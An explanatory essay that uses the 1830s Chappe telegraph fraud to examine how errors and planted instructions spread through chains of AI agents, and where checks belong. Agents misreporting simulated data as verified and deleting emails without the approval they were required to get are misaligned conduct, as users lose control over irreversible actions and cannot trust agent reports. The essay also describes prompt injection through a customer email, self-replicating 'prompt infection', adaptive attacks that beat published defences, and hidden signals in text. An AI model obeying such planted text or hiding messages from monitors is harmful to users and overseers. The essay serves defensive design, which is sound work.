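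The fraud came to light through one of the bribed men, not through any check on the line. In 1836 he fell seriously ill and told a friend about the fraud, hoping the friend would take his place. In Cofer's version, the friend went to the authorities.

Inspectors were responsible for tracing errors and punishing the operators who made them, but each false signal looked like an ordinary slip that the operator had corrected, and there was only about one every six days. Counting the corrections at each station might have exposed the fraud earlier by showing that Tours made too many errors. Comparing the dates of those errors with bond prices would have shown that they followed large price movements.

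Investigators seem to have done some of this counting afterwards. The court's papers include a list of errors by an operator named Guibout in 1833 and 1834, and signals found in a search of his house. The list begins before the date usually given for the start of the fraud. The prosecution may have wanted to compare his honest mistakes with the deliberate ones, or the fraud may have begun earlier than in most retellings. If the list is reasonably complete, it could also provide an estimate of how often one operator made mistakes, which is missing from the histories of the telegraph.

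The brothers spent time in jail awaiting trial at Tours. Standage writes that the court could not convict them because no law prohibited the misuse of a data network. Cofer agrees that there was no such law, but adds that they paid a small fine for bribery. Other retellings say they were acquitted but also fined. The court may have treated the bribery separately, or the payment may have been for the costs of the trial rather than a fine. The newspaper report covers the indictment but not the verdict, so it doesn't resolve this. Cofer also writes that France responded by making it a crime to hijack the telegraph and by banning private lines.

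The story of the fraud has also passed through a chain of retellings. Schneier's post and Sophos's article both draw on Standage's essay, so their agreement with him adds no evidence. Cofer's version lists a dress, a comb and a towel among the possible contents of the parcels, while the newspaper listed gloves, socks and neckties.

### The forged dispatch in *Monte Cristo*

Alexandre Dumas used a different kind of fraud in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, published a few years after the trial. The Count bribes a tower operator to replace the dispatch he is receiving with three signals that report a political crisis in Spain. The banker Danglars hears the news early through a contact in the government and sells his Spanish bonds at a heavy loss. The next day the government announces that the report was false, and the price recovers. Dumas puts the cost to Danglars at a million francs.

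Dumas understood how the towers worked. The operator on one side of the bribed man sees signals that don't match his own and protests frantically with the arms of his telegraph. The operator on the other side can't tell that anything is wrong, so he copies the signals, and they reach the minister. The first operator detects the forgery but can't stop it, because he can reach the towers ahead only through the man who took the bribe.

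In the novel, the government is the first victim because it believes a false dispatch, whereas the officials in Bordeaux received a true one. For this reason, one of Schneier's readers objected to the word "attack" and called the Blancs' method *steganography*, the hiding of one message inside another.

The two frauds also call for different checks. An *end check*, which examines only the final output of a chain, would have exposed Dumas's forgery but missed the Blancs' signals, because in their case the dispatch delivered in Bordeaux always matched the one Paris sent. To find those signals, somebody had to look at what passed between the towers.

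### When information reads as an instruction

The Blancs and the Count both had to bribe someone. Operators did not know what the signals meant, so a signal could not have persuaded an honest one to add another. An AI agent reads the messages it receives, so an outsider can influence it through the message alone.

A language model receives its input as one long text, which may include the developer's instructions, the user's request, a web page and a report from another agent. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. But the model generates its output from the whole text, so it may follow an instruction that appears on the web page. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

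Suppose the customer who emailed the shop about a broken parcel adds a sentence telling any program that reads the email to pay a larger refund. To the shop, the email is evidence about a complaint, and a human clerk would treat the added sentence as a brazen request. If the first agent writes that the customer has asked for a larger refund, the next agent can still see who wants the money. But if the first agent writes that a larger refund is due, the customer's demand appears to be that agent's own finding, and the agent that pays never sees the email.

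The Chappe code separated orders from information more clearly than English does. Its service signals had their own shapes, which carried no words from the code book, while English has no words that only a developer can use. But the Blancs' operator still misused the correction, a genuine service signal with a fixed meaning. This worked because anyone who controlled a tower's arms could send it. A separate form for instructions is therefore not enough if the receiver can't tell whether the sender is entitled to use it.

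### Messages from fellow agents

An agent has several reasons to trust another agent's message more than a stranger's. Its job is usually to act on the previous agent's output, and its instructions may explicitly require this, as in Sun and colleagues' office tasks. Some systems also put another agent's message where a user's request would normally go. A model trained to distrust web pages may not apply the same caution there.

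*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would carry out harmful commands on a computer when the same kind of request reached them by different routes. The table shows how many models complied in the first version of the paper and in a later one.

| Route of the request | First version (17 models) | Later version (18 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Directly in the prompt | 7 | 17 |
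| In a document the agent looked up | 9 | 15 |
| From another agent | 14 | 18 |

Attacks through a fellow agent were the most effective in both versions, but the other results changed so much that they must depend heavily on the test setup. In the later version, nearly every model succumbed to the attack whatever the route, so there was little room for the routes to differ. The table also counts models rather than attempts, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed in practice.

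A group of agents can also follow planted instructions that each agent would resist alone. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, placed harmful content on web pages and had existing multi-agent systems visit them. When the agents ran on GPT-4o, the systems executed the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the program that coordinated the agents. Some attacks worked even though the agents resisted planted instructions when tested separately.

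The division of work helps explain this. One agent reads the page and reports what is on it. The coordinating agent takes the report as a fellow agent's account of what the task requires, and passes the next step to an agent that can run code, which receives it as an ordinary assignment. As on the line from Tours, each relay can do its job properly and still help deliver the harmful content.

Developers have worked hard since GPT-4o to make models resist planted instructions, so the rates for current systems are probably lower, at least for attacks the developers know about.

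### How far a planted instruction can spread

A planted instruction does the most damage if it reaches an agent with access to money, private files or other people's accounts. A long chain makes this less likely, because every agent along the way has to pass the instruction on.

Relays that copy faithfully will also preserve a planted instruction. In Zeng's work briefs, the wrong name had at least about a 94% chance of surviving each hop. A name is easier to preserve than an instruction, which an agent might recognise and reject. But asking agents to leave nothing out, which helps preserve accurate details, will tend to preserve planted ones too.

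An instruction can spread faster if each agent writes to several others. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied planted instructions that make an agent repeat them in its own messages, much as a computer virus copies itself. They found that multi-agent systems were highly susceptible, even when the agents did not share all their messages.

The arithmetic is the same as for an infectious disease. Let k be the number of agents each agent writes to, and s the chance that a recipient accepts the instruction and repeats it. Each affected agent then affects k × s others on average. With k = 3 and s = 0.8, this average is 2.4, so one affected agent leads to about 33 newly affected agents in the fourth round. If s falls to 0.3, the average is 0.9 and the spread usually dies out. This calculation assumes that every message reaches an agent not yet affected, so the early growth must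 slow in a small system.

A designer can therefore stop an outbreak without making any agent immune. If each agent writes to three others, keeping s below one third is enough, as is letting each agent write to fewer others. But the harm may already have happened if one of the first recipients can make payments.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

The simplest defences try to make the model less likely to follow planted instructions. A developer can train it to ignore orders in documents, mark those documents more clearly, or use another model to look for suspicious text. All of this makes attacks harder, but the defences tend to work better against old attacks than new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against planted instructions and related attacks. They got past most of the defences more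 than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for attackers.

Another approach is to limit what can happen if a model follows a planted instruction. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that selects which actions to take before any model reads outside material.

Suppose a manager at the shop asks CaMeL to refund the broken parcel if the policy allows it. One language model receives only this request and writes a short program, which might open the email, find the order number, look up the price, check the policy and refund that amount. Ordinary software then runs the program. When the program needs the order number, the software gives the email to a separate language model that can read text and return an answer but can't use tools.

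If the email contains an instruction to pay a larger refund, that model may be misled, but it can only return a wrong order number. It can't add a payment or change the rule that the refund equals the price, because the program was complete before the email was opened.

A wrong order number could still send money to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. Before an action such as a payment, the software checks the labels against the designer's rules. A rule might allow refunds only to the card used to pay for the order, so a planted order number could not send the money to a new account.

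Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel, with planted instructions meant to disrupt them. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with guarantees about which actions could follow, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. In the median case, the models read about 2.8 times as much text and wrote about 2.7 times as much. The loss of seven percentage points seems acceptable for a system that handles money, though the extra text could matter more for one that handles millions of cheap requests.

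CaMeL fails some tasks because of its design. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, the program can't list the actions before the email is read, and CaMeL prevents the email's content from determining the actions. Many jobs are partly like this, such as following a repair manual or dealing with whatever an error message reports.

The designer also has to write the rules. If they are too strict, the system keeps asking the user for permission, and a user who has approved fifty harmless requests may not read the next one carefully.

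CaMeL's guarantees cover actions and the movement of data, but not whether the data is true. If the customer lies about the damage, the program can follow every rule and still pay. The false Boeing figure would also pass, because it contained no instruction and was the kind of value the analyst had asked for.

### Hidden signals in rewritten text

Someone can also leak information through actions that look harmless. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the number of times a program contacts an outside website could reveal a private number to the site's owner, even if no message contains it. The man outside Bordeaux got his news in much the same way, by watching traffic that the government had no reason to hide from him.

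Hidden signals should be harder to send through agents that rewrite text. The Blancs' signal depended on operators copying every shape, including the mistakes, and the director at Tours would have destroyed it by decoding the dispatch. Similarly, an agent that rewords a message will tend to destroy a signal hidden in the original wording.

Paraphrasing may not destroy all the hidden information. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, trained models to hide information in their text and then had the text paraphrased. Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited even their best hiding method to 3 bits per kilobyte of text (roughly 170 English words). That is too little to smuggle out a document, but the Blancs needed only one bit to know whether bonds had risen or fallen, and two more would have distinguished four sizes of movement.

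Rewriting offers much less protection against planted instructions. A demand for a larger refund has the same effect after an agent rewords it, and it may no longer look like something the customer wrote.

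## Where checks belong in a chain

A designer can put a check in four places along a chain. Each relay can compare the next relay's copy with the message it sent, as Chappe's operators did with every signal. Someone partway along can decode the message and see whether it makes sense, as the director at Tours did. The receiver can test the finished message. Relays can also pass the original along with the message, so that any of them can consult it.

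The shop with the broken parcel could use any of these. The agent that summarised the customer's email could read the next agent's recommendation and object if that agent misread the summary. A reviewing agent could read the recommendation on its own. A clerk could compare the proposed refund with the email before the shop pays. Or every agent could receive the email along with the summary.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
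|---|---|---|---|
| By the previous relay | A copying error, before it goes further | Anything already wrong when it reached that relay | A short wait at every hop |
| By decoding midway | A message that makes no sense | A believable wrong word or number | A reader who understands the message, and one more place for errors |
| At the end | Any difference from the original, if the receiver has it | Harm done along the way | Repeating or repairing the whole chain |
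| Against a source carried along | A claim that differs from the source, at any hop | Errors in the source | Longer messages and more reading |

Decoding messages midway along the chain probably works less well for agents than it did for the telegraph, because an agent's mistakes are usually more believable than "bishop" in place of "battalion".

### The end-to-end argument

The best-known argument for checking at the end comes from computer networks. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, consider a program that copies a file from one computer's disk to another's. The network can damage the data, but so can the disks, either computer's memory and the software that moves the data. Even with a perfect network, the other parts could still corrupt the file, so the program needs its own check.

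A file transfer program can use a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if the contents do. After the transfer, the receiving computer reads the file back from its disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to the sending computer. If it differs from the original checksum, the program transfers the file again. With this check in place, a more reliable network makes repeat transfers rarer but doesn't make the final copy more correct.

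The paper gives an example from M.I.T. of what can otherwise go wrong. Gateways, computers that pass data from one network to the next, connected several local networks there. The system checked the data on every hop between gateways, so programmers assumed transfers were reliable, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million as it copied data from its input to output. The checks passed because they covered only the journey between gateways. Over time the fault corrupted the source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

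A divisional station on the Chappe network had the same weakness. If a clerk decoded a dispatch correctly but then encoded the wrong word, the error would reach Bordeaux even if the operators on both sides copied every signal perfectly.

Agent systems can also fail between checks. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 runs, the language model provider's content filter had stopped the directing agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Checks at the handoffs between agents could not have caught these answers, because they never passed through a handoff.

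Saltzer and colleagues still see a use for checks on each hop. The chance that a whole file arrives intact falls exponentially with its length, so a program that relies only on repeating failed transfers can spend most of its time repeating them.

Suppose Lille had telegraphed every dispatch back to Paris for comparison. On the 15-station line in the earlier example, with one copying error per thousand and no checks by neighbours, both journeys would succeed only 34% of the time, so each dispatch would need about three round trips on average. If neighbours caught 95% of the errors, 95% of first attempts would succeed. The comparison in Paris would guarantee that the dispatch had arrived correctly, and the neighbours' checks would reduce how often it had to be resent.

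The argument also depends on where the ends are. A sender usually wants to know whether the receiver acted on a message, but an acknowledgement shows only that it arrived. In the shop, the ends that matter are the customer's complaint and the payment, so a perfect match between the first agent's summary and the last agent's input would prove little if the summary misreported the email.

Accuracy along the way also matters more when the receiver can't ask the sender about an error. A listener on a telephone call can tolerate some damaged sound because they can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence, while someone who plays a recorded message later has no chance to ask. A manager who can question the agents that wrote a report is in a similar position to the listener on the call.

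### A test of placement

Singh and Pawar tested where checks work best in a pipeline like the one in their Boeing example, with all four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They planted 346 errors and ran the pipeline with no checks, with a check on only the final report, and with a check on the text at each of the three handoffs. The check was a simple program that compared numbers, allowing a difference of 2%. At the handoffs, it added an instruction for the next agent to use the correct figure.

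| | No check | End check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than having one at all. Their test doesn't support this, because the end check ran after the last agent had finished, when no agent was left to correct anything. The runs with an end check were in effect more runs with no check, so the difference of 2.3 percentage points between the two groups is presumably chance.

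The end check that Saltzer and colleagues describe includes a retry, so a fairer test would have sent the flagged report back for correction. In Singh and Pawar's earlier experiment, a similar program still flagged 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's text, so a final check that included correction would have had many flagged errors to correct.

The quality scores need the same caution. The scores for no check and an end check differ by 0.28, although the end check changed nothing, so the 0.23 drop with checks at every handoff may also be chance. Quality may still have fallen, because in 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the wrong figure was removed but never replaced with the right one, which left a gap in the report. The rater judged only internal consistency, without the company filings, so a correct figure earned no more credit than a false one that fitted the text.

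The checks also used reference answers, which a company running such a pipeline would not have. The company's checks would have to find the right figure in the filings, and would sometimes find the wrong one. With the reference answers, the checks raised only one false alarm and added about 0.9 seconds to a run.

The three checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors. Singh and Pawar treat what each check missed as its chance of letting an error through, and multiply:

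0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The three checks together caught 266 errors, or 76.9%, rather than the 89% that multiplication predicts. That was only five more than the first check caught alone, because the later checks mostly caught the same errors again. Multiplication works only if an error that gets past one check is no more likely than other errors to get past the next. These checks were copies of one program, so a figure written in a form that one copy couldn't match would often get past the others too.

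Catching an error twice can still be useful. The first check flagged 75.4% of the errors, but 70.2% remained in the analyst's text. The analyst must often have ignored the note, or repeated the wrong figure beside the right one. The share fell to 24.6% in the writer's text, compared with 65.9% without any checks. The second check's reminder may have caused much of this drop, but Singh and Pawar didn't run the pipeline with the first check alone, so we can't tell how much.

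The 10.7% for the third check is also less alarming than it looks, because three quarters of the errors had already gone from the text by then. The check caught roughly 43% of those that remained, compared with about 78% for the first check and 74% for the second by the same calculation. Singh and Pawar take the 10.7% to mean that nearly nine errors in ten can't be recovered once a writer has worked them into prose. Errors did become harder to catch in prose, but a program that only compared numbers could still catch many of them.

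The advice to check the first handoff first is sensible anyway, because no agent has built anything on the error yet.

### Voting on a million steps

Some chains are too long for even an exact end check to be practical. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built such a chain to solve the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

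Each agent made one move. It received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned its move and the new position. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025.

For every move, the system asked fresh copies of the model until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. Suppose each call is right with probability p and the wrong calls all give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

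p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error per thousand moves. At exactly that rate, using one agent per move would give an even chance of a mistake within 693 moves. Requiring the chosen move to lead by two votes would give a 35% chance of completing the whole puzzle, and requiring a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. The actual run finished without an error.

A program could have checked this result at the end by replaying the moves. But without the votes, practically every attempt would have failed that check, and retrying would not have helped. This is an extreme case of the argument Saltzer and colleagues make about long files.

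The formula assumes independent errors, which was nearly true here. When the model ran twice over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong in both runs. But some steps in the full puzzle were much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words), because both were signs of confused reasoning. Answers above about 700 tokens were wrong around one time in ten. Discarding these answers meant that the first two votes were both wrong on fewer steps.

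The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so no agent had to plan. Each position contained everything the next agent needed, and a program could immediately check whether two answers matched. Few office tasks have these features. Voting can test how well agents carried out a step, but not whether the information they received was correct. It would not have corrected the Boeing report, because every copy of the analyst would have calculated the same 8.3% rise from the same false cost.

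Voting took at least three calls for every move, over three million in all. Giving each agent more moves would not have saved money in the long run. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per agent, because longer answers are less likely to be entirely correct and to match one another.

### Checking only the finished proof

In one case from mathematics, a check at the end was enough for a much messier process. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that, under these equations, a fluid starting at rest can reach infinite speed even when the force on it is smooth.

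OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents that worked in parallel and reached the result after 88 hours. The work on this problem took 2.7 million messages. If just one in a hundred contained a mistake, 27,000 messages would be faulty.

Any mistakes the agents made earlier in the chain no longer mattered once the finished proof had passed its check. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote the proof out in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every logical step. Writing and verifying this version took a further 17 hours. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics. The agents probably also tested one another's ideas as they worked, which would have saved time, but the correctness of the proof doesn't depend on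 those tests.

This worked because a formal proof contains everything needed to check it, whereas the evidence for the Boeing report's figures is in the company's accounts. Exact checking was impractical for most mathematics until recently. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls how tedious it used to be to write a proof in a form that a computer could verify. In this case, writing the proof in that form took about a fifth as long as finding it.

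Lean verifies that a proof establishes a particular statement, but people have to decide whether that statement is the one they care about. For example, OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof uses an outside force designed to make the equations break down. The official description of the prize problem allows this, but according to Howlett in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, most experts were more interested in fluids with no outside force, and that case was still open when OpenAI published.

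### When an end check is enough

An end check is enough if it can test the finished output against the source or an exact rule, if the chain can repeat or repair failed work, and if no relay has done anything irreversible before the check. The Navier–Stokes proof met all three conditions. A check on the shop's refunds must come before the payment, because a clerk who finds a mistake afterwards has to ask the customer for the money back. An end check also can't reveal a leak along the way, such as the Blancs' signals.

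The amount of repeated work depends on the length of the chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step takes one unit of work and goes wrong 5% of the time, and that a perfect check takes half a unit. If the only check is at the end, any error means redoing the whole chain, whereas checking after every step means redoing only the step that failed. The table gives the average work needed to get a correct result.

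| Steps | End check only | Check after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| 50 | 656 | 79 |

The two methods take about the same amount of work at seven or eight steps. The number of steps at which they match is higher with better agents and lower when checks take less work. The calculation also assumes that a second attempt succeeds or fails independently of the first. If a model misreads the same table in the accounts every time, starting again repeats the mistake.

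On these numbers, a four-agent pipeline that writes financial reports could manage with one good check at the end. The checker would need access to the company's filings and the authority to send the report back. It would also need a record of which line in the filings each claim came from, which is often lost by the end of the chain.

### Records and signatures

A provenance record keeps that information. For the 8.3% rise, it would list the two costs the analyst used and the page of the accounts where the research agent supposedly found each one. A checker could then open the page and see $63.1 billion instead of $71.2 billion.

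The language model that read Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs also judged which kind of control would have most directly addressed the main fault in each. Provenance, which means tracking where each claim came from, ranked first, with 20 runs. In most of these, an agent had made up facts, which a rule against storing claims without a source would have kept out. A separate judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have addressed faults in 74% of the runs, compared with 38% for provenance. These are the model's judgments, and nobody reran the systems with the controls in place to test them.

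Agents may ignore a source sent along with the message. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents must ignore such evidence less often in ordinary use, since all these runs failed. Still, an instruction to open the filing and compare one particular number probably helps more than attaching the filing to every message. A reference to the right page also keeps the next agent's input short, if that agent can open the document.

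Provenance can also limit the damage after someone has found an error. *Airlock* (2026) describes a system that traces which future work would depend on a suspect item, so that it can stop that work and leave the rest running. The stop has to arrive before any command it is meant to block. In a test with agents that controlled household devices, including lamps, cruder responses did more harm. Stopping the faulty agent's whole team protected the lamps but also shut down the assistant the user was talking to, and blocking all device commands left an unrelated agent unable to do its job.

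Digital signatures address the narrower problem of detecting messages that were altered or forged in transit. To sign a message, a program combines its text with a secret key to produce a long number. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the number was made from that text with that secret key. If a relay changes a single character, the check fails. A signature would have exposed the forged dispatch in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, because the bribed operator could not have signed it in the sender's name. However, the research agent could have signed the false $71.2 billion with its own key, so a signature would not have exposed that figure.

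Signatures also work poorly when agents rewrite what they receive. The customer's signature covers the email but not a summary of it. A pipeline can send the signed email with the summary, or have each agent sign its own text. Signing each text gives a reliable record of who wrote what, which helps trace faults. Somebody still has to read the email to see whether the summary is fair.

### Coordinating agents

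In many systems, agents return their work to a coordinating agent instead of passing it straight down a line. The coordinator hands out tasks, reads the results and decides what to do next, so in principle it can stop an error before another agent uses it.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four ways of organising a group of agents, across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. It found that errors were amplified 17.2 times when agents worked separately and a program only joined their outputs, and 4.4 times when the group had a coordinator.

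These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the amount of text in the logs, and don't count wrong answers. By the study's more direct measure, groups failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. A 17-fold rise in failures would have been impossible on some tasks, because a single agent already failed 43% of the planning tasks and 65% of the financial ones.

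The benefit of a coordinator depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Single agent | Separate agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | at least 55% | 63% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

In the financial tasks, several agents could research different questions at once, and the coordinator could combine their answers. In the planning tasks, each step depended on the previous one. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. The coordinated group gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, and spent much of its effort on messages. The coordinator limited some of the harm from dividing the work, but leaving the work to one agent would have been better. Across the tasks, a coordinated group's overhead was 285% of what a single agent needed. The newest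 models in the study were from 2025, and current ones may coordinate better.

*MASIF* (2026) examined how systems recover from failures along the way. The agent that made an error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and found a way around it in another 14.3%. A coordinator stepped in successfully in 9.8%, and a different agent further down the chain made up for the error in only 1.4%. In one successful case, a coordinator noticed that an attempt to extract information from a video file had failed and sent another agent to search the web instead.

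That failure was easy to notice. Coordinators seem better at handling work that visibly stops than false statements that look like finished work. *LabourCrew* (2026), a system for questions of labour law, recovered most of its earlier failures once a supervising agent kept one agent's crash from bringing down the rest. Retrying timed-out calls recovered more. Runs also became faster on average, because the system wasted less work on attempts that were going to fail. The remaining failures seemed to come mainly from missing evidence, which a retry can't supply.

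A coordinator can also detect a problem but respond to the wrong part of it. In the Magentic-One runs, the coordinator's log often recorded that the agents were stuck in a loop. The coordinator then wrote a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

Authority can be an obstacle too. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a test in which agents responded to a break-in on a computer network. The lead agent isolated the wrong server. An analyst agent identified the right one, cited the evidence and asked for the change. The lead replied that it could not authorise a different target and told the analyst to note the conflict in its own record. The analyst had no power to make the change itself. Its written account named the right server, but the isolated-server field in the final record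 still listed the wrong one.

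## What changes because the relays are software

A Chappe tower could show only one signal at a time, so it could not send the original dispatch along with the copy. But a program can attach the customer's email to every message in the shop's pipeline, so the agent that pays the refund receives it exactly as the customer wrote it, even if the agents in between summarised it badly.

If the last agent never sees the original message, this is usually because a designer chose not to send it. *Handoffs*, a page of the manual for OpenAI's agent-building software, describes two kinds of function a developer can supply, one that filters what the next agent receives and one that summarizes the earlier conversation.

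Agents can also leave the original where it is and pass on its location. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* recommends that agents save their work to files and send the coordinating agent a reference, to reduce the "game of telephone". At the end, a separate agent goes through the documents and the report to find the passage that supports each claim.

### Why agents still summarise

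The best reason not to forward everything is that a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Some models' windows have grown to about a million tokens, but the work has grown too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run of some current tests produces several hundred thousand tokens on average.

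Forwarding everything also makes the total amount of reading grow faster than the length of the chain. Suppose each agent writes 5,000 tokens and receives everything the earlier agents wrote. In a chain of ten, the last agent reads 45,000 tokens and all ten together read 225,000. In a chain of 100, the last agent reads 495,000 tokens and the whole chain reads nearly 25 million, 110 times as much as the chain of ten.

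*Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, calls the raw record of earlier work "large, noisy, and unbounded". Giving the new agent only the code files took few resources at first, but the agent then had to repeat tests and reconstruct what the previous agent had intended.

An agent with the whole history can still miss things. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on continuing another agent's unfinished work in 739 invented tasks. Each model received the last part of the history, an organised statement of about the same length, or the full history. The table shows how often the weakest and strongest models met every requirement of a task.

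| What the new agent received | Weakest model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| The last part of the history | 28% | 45% |
| An organised statement | 37% | 52% |
| The full history | 42% | 58% |

This is a strict standard, because each task had between 8 and 17 requirements. With the full history, GPT-5.4 met 94.5% of the requirements on average but missed at least one in 42% of the tasks. Li and colleagues also selected tasks that depended on the earlier history, so the three versions might differ less in ordinary work.

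Summaries seem to lose rules more easily than results. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: they could not use the internet, copy the original or submit a disguised version of it. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary an agent wrote of its own work, and about two were missing after the tenth. Two models with large context windows scored about as well however often they had to summarise, because they could reread their code on disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

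Real users could lose more than these tests suggest. In recorded sessions between people and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needed the user's approval before deleting emails. The summary left out this requirement and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without asking. The paper proposes a separate program that copies such requirements and keeps them apart from the summary.

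A designer can send the rules word for word, keep the full record on disk and summarise the rest. That seems a sensible compromise, since a rule is usually a sentence or two and takes almost no space to forward exactly. Writing each summary from the full record also helps, as Liu found in the text games with hidden rules. With GPT-6.1 Sol, notes written from the full record contained 47% of a game's rules, compared with 24% for notes written from the previous note.

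### Noticing errors and adopting them

Because an agent understands its input, it may notice a mistake that the agent before it missed. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested how well models corrected the same kinds of error in their own output and in text from elsewhere. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to catch. The models are now old, but the result is a reason to have a draft checked by a new agent instead of the one that wrote it.

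The new agent needs something to check the draft against. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) split the work of solving arithmetic word problems among four agents. The first extracted the facts, the second set up the calculation, the third carried it out and the fourth wrote the answer. Each saw only the previous agent's output. Bu and colleagues then planted a wrong step and a wrong answer in the first agent's message.

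With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, the pipeline kept only 37% of its normal accuracy. When the second agent could also see the original problem, the pipeline kept 76%, and the change added about 60 tokens per problem. Showing the problem to the later agents as well did not help further.

Bu and colleagues also tried adding an inspecting agent. Across four small models, accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher when the inspector was given the problem than when it was not. With two of the models, the inspector without the problem changed no results. Even without a planted error, the four-agent pipeline did worse than one call to the same model in three of four cases, so replacing the pipeline with a single call may have been the best fix.

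An agent can also follow a wrong message even when it has good evidence. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions and material that could answer them, such as encyclopedia passages or the structure of a database. Each model answered with and without a message from an earlier agent.

After reading the earlier agent's message, the models gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions they could answer correctly without it. The rate reached 32% for the worst combination of model and test. Most of these errors happened when the earlier agent was wrong, so the risk from a wrong message must be higher than 11%. In 77 of the 82 cases that Gong and colleagues examined closely, the model had copied the earlier agent's wrong answer exactly.

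Several obvious remedies failed. Describing the message as unverified tool output made no clear difference, and neither did telling the model to put the evidence first. Having the model write its own answer before it saw the message didn't protect that answer. A general warning helped a little, and pointing to the exact location of the error helped more.

But discarding messages can do more harm than good. On the database questions, removing a wrong message raised accuracy by 10.9 points, while removing a right one lowered it by about 20.7. A program that removes suspicious messages therefore breaks even only if about two-thirds of the messages it removes are wrong. On another set of questions, where wrong messages did less harm, that share would have to be 94%.

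A relay that understands a text can also change its meaning while keeping it plausible. Sun and colleagues included handoffs in which approval of an earlier, similar case took the place of the approval the present case required.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) measured the damage models did by repeatedly editing documents from 52 fields, including computer code and musical notation. After 20 rounds, three of the strongest models then available had corrupted 25% of the content on average. The damage came as occasional severe errors rather than a small loss in every round, so a reader who checked a few pages could easily miss it. Newer models may do better.

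### Models that make the same mistakes

Every agent in a pipeline may run on the same model, as if one man worked every tower on the line. Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

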